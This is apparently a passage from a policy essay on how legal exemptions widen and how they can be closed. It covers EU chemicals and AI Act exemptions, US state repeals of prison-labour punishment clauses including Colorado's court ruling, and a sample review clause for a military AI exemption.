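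- Workers who handled exempt substances would get protection and monitoring.
- Where possible, someone would monitor soil, water and air near defence sites.
- In a factory that served both markets, the exemption would normally cover only output made exclusively for defence.

The committees were willing to exempt a production line's entire output if its civilian and defence work could not be separated. The manufacturer would have had to document that the work was inseparable, and governments would have reviewed the extension regularly. The extension would not have covered substances that cause cancer or harm reproduction, or production lines rebuilt just to qualify.

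The new REACH article contains none of these conditions. A recital says governments should allow exemptions only where "justified as necessary in the interests of defence", which adds little to the article. The final text also does not deal with mixed production lines. If a factory makes the same paint for tanks and tractors, its government will have to decide whether exempting the tractor paint is necessary for defence. The factory has an obvious interest in getting that exemption, and makers of dual-use AI systems would have the same interest.

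The same package lets governments leave sensitive defence information out of their reports under a separate law on long-lasting pollutants, as long as the EU and its members still meet their international reporting duties. Drafters should look out for bills that both widen exemptions and reduce reporting, because reduced reporting makes later widening harder to detect.

The Good Lobby complains that the EU's omnibus bills pass important deregulation with little scrutiny by calling it simplification. The excerpted complaint is mainly about licences for moving military goods. It applies less fairly to the chemicals amendment, which states its aim, than to the cut-off date in the AI omnibus, where the recital presents a permanent benefit for some products as a clarification of a "grace period".

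### Repealing the punishment clause in the states

The campaign against punishment clauses in American state constitutions offers a rare look at voters trying to close an old exemption. In *On the Fifth Anniversary of Juneteenth as a National Holiday*, Pareene (2026) counted nine states that banned slavery without exception as of June 2026. Rhode Island has done so since the 1840s, and the other eight removed the exception during the current campaign, beginning with Colorado in 2018.

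The table uses results and wording collected by Davidson (2025), in *No Exceptions*, with Nevada's percentage from 2 News' *Nevada Question #4*.

| State | Year | Voted yes | What the proposal added to the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 2018 | 66% | Nothing |
| Nebraska | 2020 | 68% | Nothing |
| Utah | 2020 | 81% | The ban does not apply to the otherwise lawful administration of criminal justice |
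| Alabama | 2022 | 76%, with other changes | Nothing |
| Oregon | 2022 | 56% | Courts may order education, treatment or community service |
| Tennessee | 2022 | 80% | Convicted prisoners may still work |
| Vermont | 2022 | 89% | Nothing |
| Nevada | 2024 | 61% | Nothing |
| Louisiana | 2022 | Rejected | Similar to Utah |
| California | 2024 | 47% | No discipline for refusing work |

Utah's voters removed one exemption and approved another that could be just as wide, depending on what a court considers "lawful". The new exemption may make little practical difference, because a Utah statute already required prison work to be voluntary. In Louisiana, the measure's sponsor turned against it because of the same wording. The state's constitution already banned slavery outright and allowed involuntary servitude only as a punishment, so opponents feared that the new text would permit more than the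 old. Other campaigners supported the measure anyway, because they expected no second chance and hoped that any change would give prisoners something to argue in court.

### Why California voted no

California's Proposition 6 failed on the day Nevada's measure passed, although nobody had submitted an argument against Proposition 6 for the official voter guide (California Secretary of State, *Eliminates Constitutional Provision Allowing Involuntary Servitude for Incarcerated Persons*). Party politics doesn't explain the different results well, since Nevada voted for Donald Trump that day and California did not.

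The ballot wording is a better explanation. Nevada's question asked voters to remove language authorising "slavery and involuntary servitude", while California's title mentioned only involuntary servitude. The title was accurate, because California's constitution already banned slavery without exception. But many people who would vote against slavery may not know what involuntary servitude is. If so, California's more carefully worded exemption was harder to repeal because it sounded less shocking.

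California's measure would also have had a more obvious effect than Nevada's. It expressly barred prisons from disciplining anyone who refused a work assignment, whereas Nevada's voters could see theirs as symbolic. Californians also favoured being tough on crime, and in the same election they approved heavier penalties for some theft and drug offences by a large majority. ABC News' *California voters reject measure that would have banned forced prison labor* adds that the proposal belonged to a package of reparations measures, which may have reduced its support. None of this proves which cause mattered most, but ballot wording had caused trouble before. Colorado's first attempt failed in 2016, with 50.3 percent against, and news reports blamed confusing language.

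### What changed in Colorado's prisons

For more than seven years after Colorado voted in 2018 to amend its constitution, prisoners still had to work. The prison department did not change its policies or even check whether they complied with the amended constitution, according to court findings reported in *Judge Orders Colorado to Stop Throwing Prisoners in Solitary* (Covert, 2026).

Those findings came from a class action that prisoners filed in February 2022. According to the Denver District Court's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2026), the state accepted that staff had imposed minor sanctions more than 10,000 times in four years for failure to work, and had held more than 1,000 disciplinary hearings. Most of these cases did not lead to isolation, but the department's policies allowed it.

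In June 2020 a prisoner named Nadia Reed finished her shift in a prison kitchen and refused an order to stay longer. The department's rules appeared to forbid isolating someone for a single refusal. But two other prisoners had refused at the same moment, so staff also charged Reed with creating a disruption. With two offences on her record, she spent 23 hours a day in a cell for fourteen days, and the department moved her to a higher security level.

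Judge Sarah Wallace called this "procedural stacking" and a "transparent loophole". The state constitution no longer had an exemption, but staff could still punish refusal by reclassifying it as something else, much as Southern legislatures once reclassified unemployment as vagrancy.

On 13 February 2026 Wallace ruled that the department's policies amounted to involuntary servitude. She ordered it not to isolate people for refusing work if the isolation lasted more than 22 hours a day over more than two days, or three at a weekend, and not to add second charges for the same refusal. She suspended the order for 28 days so the state could appeal, and in mid-March the department was still considering what to do.

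Under the ruling, prisoners who refuse work can still lose privileges and the chance of earlier release, which Wallace treated as pressure but not as servitude in themselves. The court had also refused in 2022 to strike down the work statutes. Even so, the repeal made the case possible. Under the old clause, the state could have argued that forced labour was a lawful punishment, and the court expressly declined to read that exception back into the new text.

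### Amendment, courts, guidance and enforcement

Amending the text is the most durable way to close an exemption, since officials cannot easily reverse it. But an amendment needs a majority, and the negotiations can produce a new exemption, as in Utah. It also does not change practice by itself. Rhode Island has banned slavery without exception for more than 180 years and still requires its prisoners to work.

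A court can act without a majority and can order a particular practice to stop. But the Colorado case took four years, and the judgment on Japanese whaling came 27 years after the first Antarctic programme. Someone with the right to sue must also bring the case. In Alabama, which repealed its clause in 2022, a judge dismissed a case brought by prisoners because they lacked standing and the state was immune, without considering what the new text meant.

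Official guidance is the quickest and cheapest way to narrow an exemption that has widened, and it suits wording that is vague but still allows a narrow reading. The European Commission could publish its narrow reading of the AI Act's research exemption long before its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic reaches a court. But guidance doesn't bind judges, and a later government can quietly replace it.

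Guidance can also weaken a repeal. In 2018, Colorado's official voter booklet described removing the exception as possibly "redundant" and described prison work favorably. Four years later, an appeals court relied on the booklet when it rejected a challenge by Andrew Lamar, a prisoner who had objected to low pay and lost privileges. Sponsors should not reassure voters that a repeal will change nothing if they want it to have an effect.

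Enforcement works best where the text is already clear but people ignore it. It depends on money, staff and timely action. For the AI systems it supervises, the EU's AI Office has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day a continuing violation ends. If a company misused an exemption for a year and then stopped, and a reviewer discovered this six years later, the office could no longer fine the company.

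In practice these methods depend on one another. Colorado needed a vote to remove the exemption and a lawsuit to establish what the vote had changed. It now needs someone to check the disciplinary records, because prison staff could find a third way to describe a refusal to work.

### Why closing is harder than granting

A legislature can grant an exemption in one vote. Closing one that has widened requires someone to notice the widening, prove it, win a vote or a case, and then change the habits of people who have worked under the exemption for years.

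By then other people rely on the exemption as well. About 80 percent of American prison labour goes into running the prisons themselves, according to a report that Davidson cites, and Pareene gives a 2004 estimate that this work was worth $9 billion a year. A state that made the work truly voluntary might have to raise wages or hire staff. The effect estimated in California's voter guide was much smaller, probably no more than tens of millions of dollars a year and possibly a saving, so the costs may be lower than people fear.

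Stopping new exemptions is much easier than ending old ones, because the law often protects those who relied on an exemption. The Commission's new power to limit AI Act duties for products lasts five years, then renews automatically for another five unless the Parliament or the Council objects. Either can revoke the power at any time, but the limits the Commission has already set would remain. Companies that designed products around those limits would otherwise face sudden costs, which is a fair concern.

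Reviews also tend to focus on provisions other than exemptions. Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether to change the list of bans and the list of high-risk uses. The Commission need not review the exemptions in Article 2 until the general review of the Act, due by August 2029.

### Writing the review into the exemption

When granting an exemption, a drafter can make it easier to close later, because the people asking for it still need the drafter's agreement. The following clause uses a military exemption as an example.

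1. The purpose of this exemption is to let the armed forces use AI in military operations without revealing how it works. It covers only uses that serve this purpose.
2. Within six months, the regulator must publish how many systems rely on this exemption, by kind of use, and how many systems the armed forces have in total.
3. Every three years, a reviewer who does not work for the armed forces or their suppliers must compare the current uses with paragraph 1 and with the first count, and publish the findings.
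4. If the reviewer finds that a narrower exemption would serve the purpose equally well, the regulator must narrow it by order. The regulator may not widen it.
5. The order must also apply to systems already in use, after a transition of up to one year.
6. If a review is late, nobody may begin a new kind of use under this exemption until the reviewer publishes it.

The stated purpose gives courts something more definite to interpret than the word "military", and spares later reviewers from reconstructing what legislators meant from old speeches. The first count has to be made early, because a count made after ten years of reclassification would make the widened exemption look normal. For secret systems, the published figures could again be ranges.

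Paragraph 5 avoids the permanent protection that the EU gave to older AI systems. Suppliers will dislike it, since a year is a short time to redesign a system that may have taken ten years to build. A drafter could allow longer for named weapons programmes, provided the law sets a final date for each.

Some regulators will not want to confront a defence ministry. The word "must" in paragraph 4 helps, because if the law gives competitors or campaign groups the right to sue, they could ask a court to order the regulator to act. In the United States, Congress would have to pass a law to cancel the regulator's order. A simple vote of both houses would not be enough, for the same reason that Congress lost its veto over emergencies.

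The clause could also be too strict. By 2036, armed forces will probably need to use AI in ways that nobody can describe today, and a purpose written now may exclude some of them. The legislature can then amend paragraph 1, but it would have to do so openly and explain why, as the EU did when it broadened the defence exemption for chemicals.
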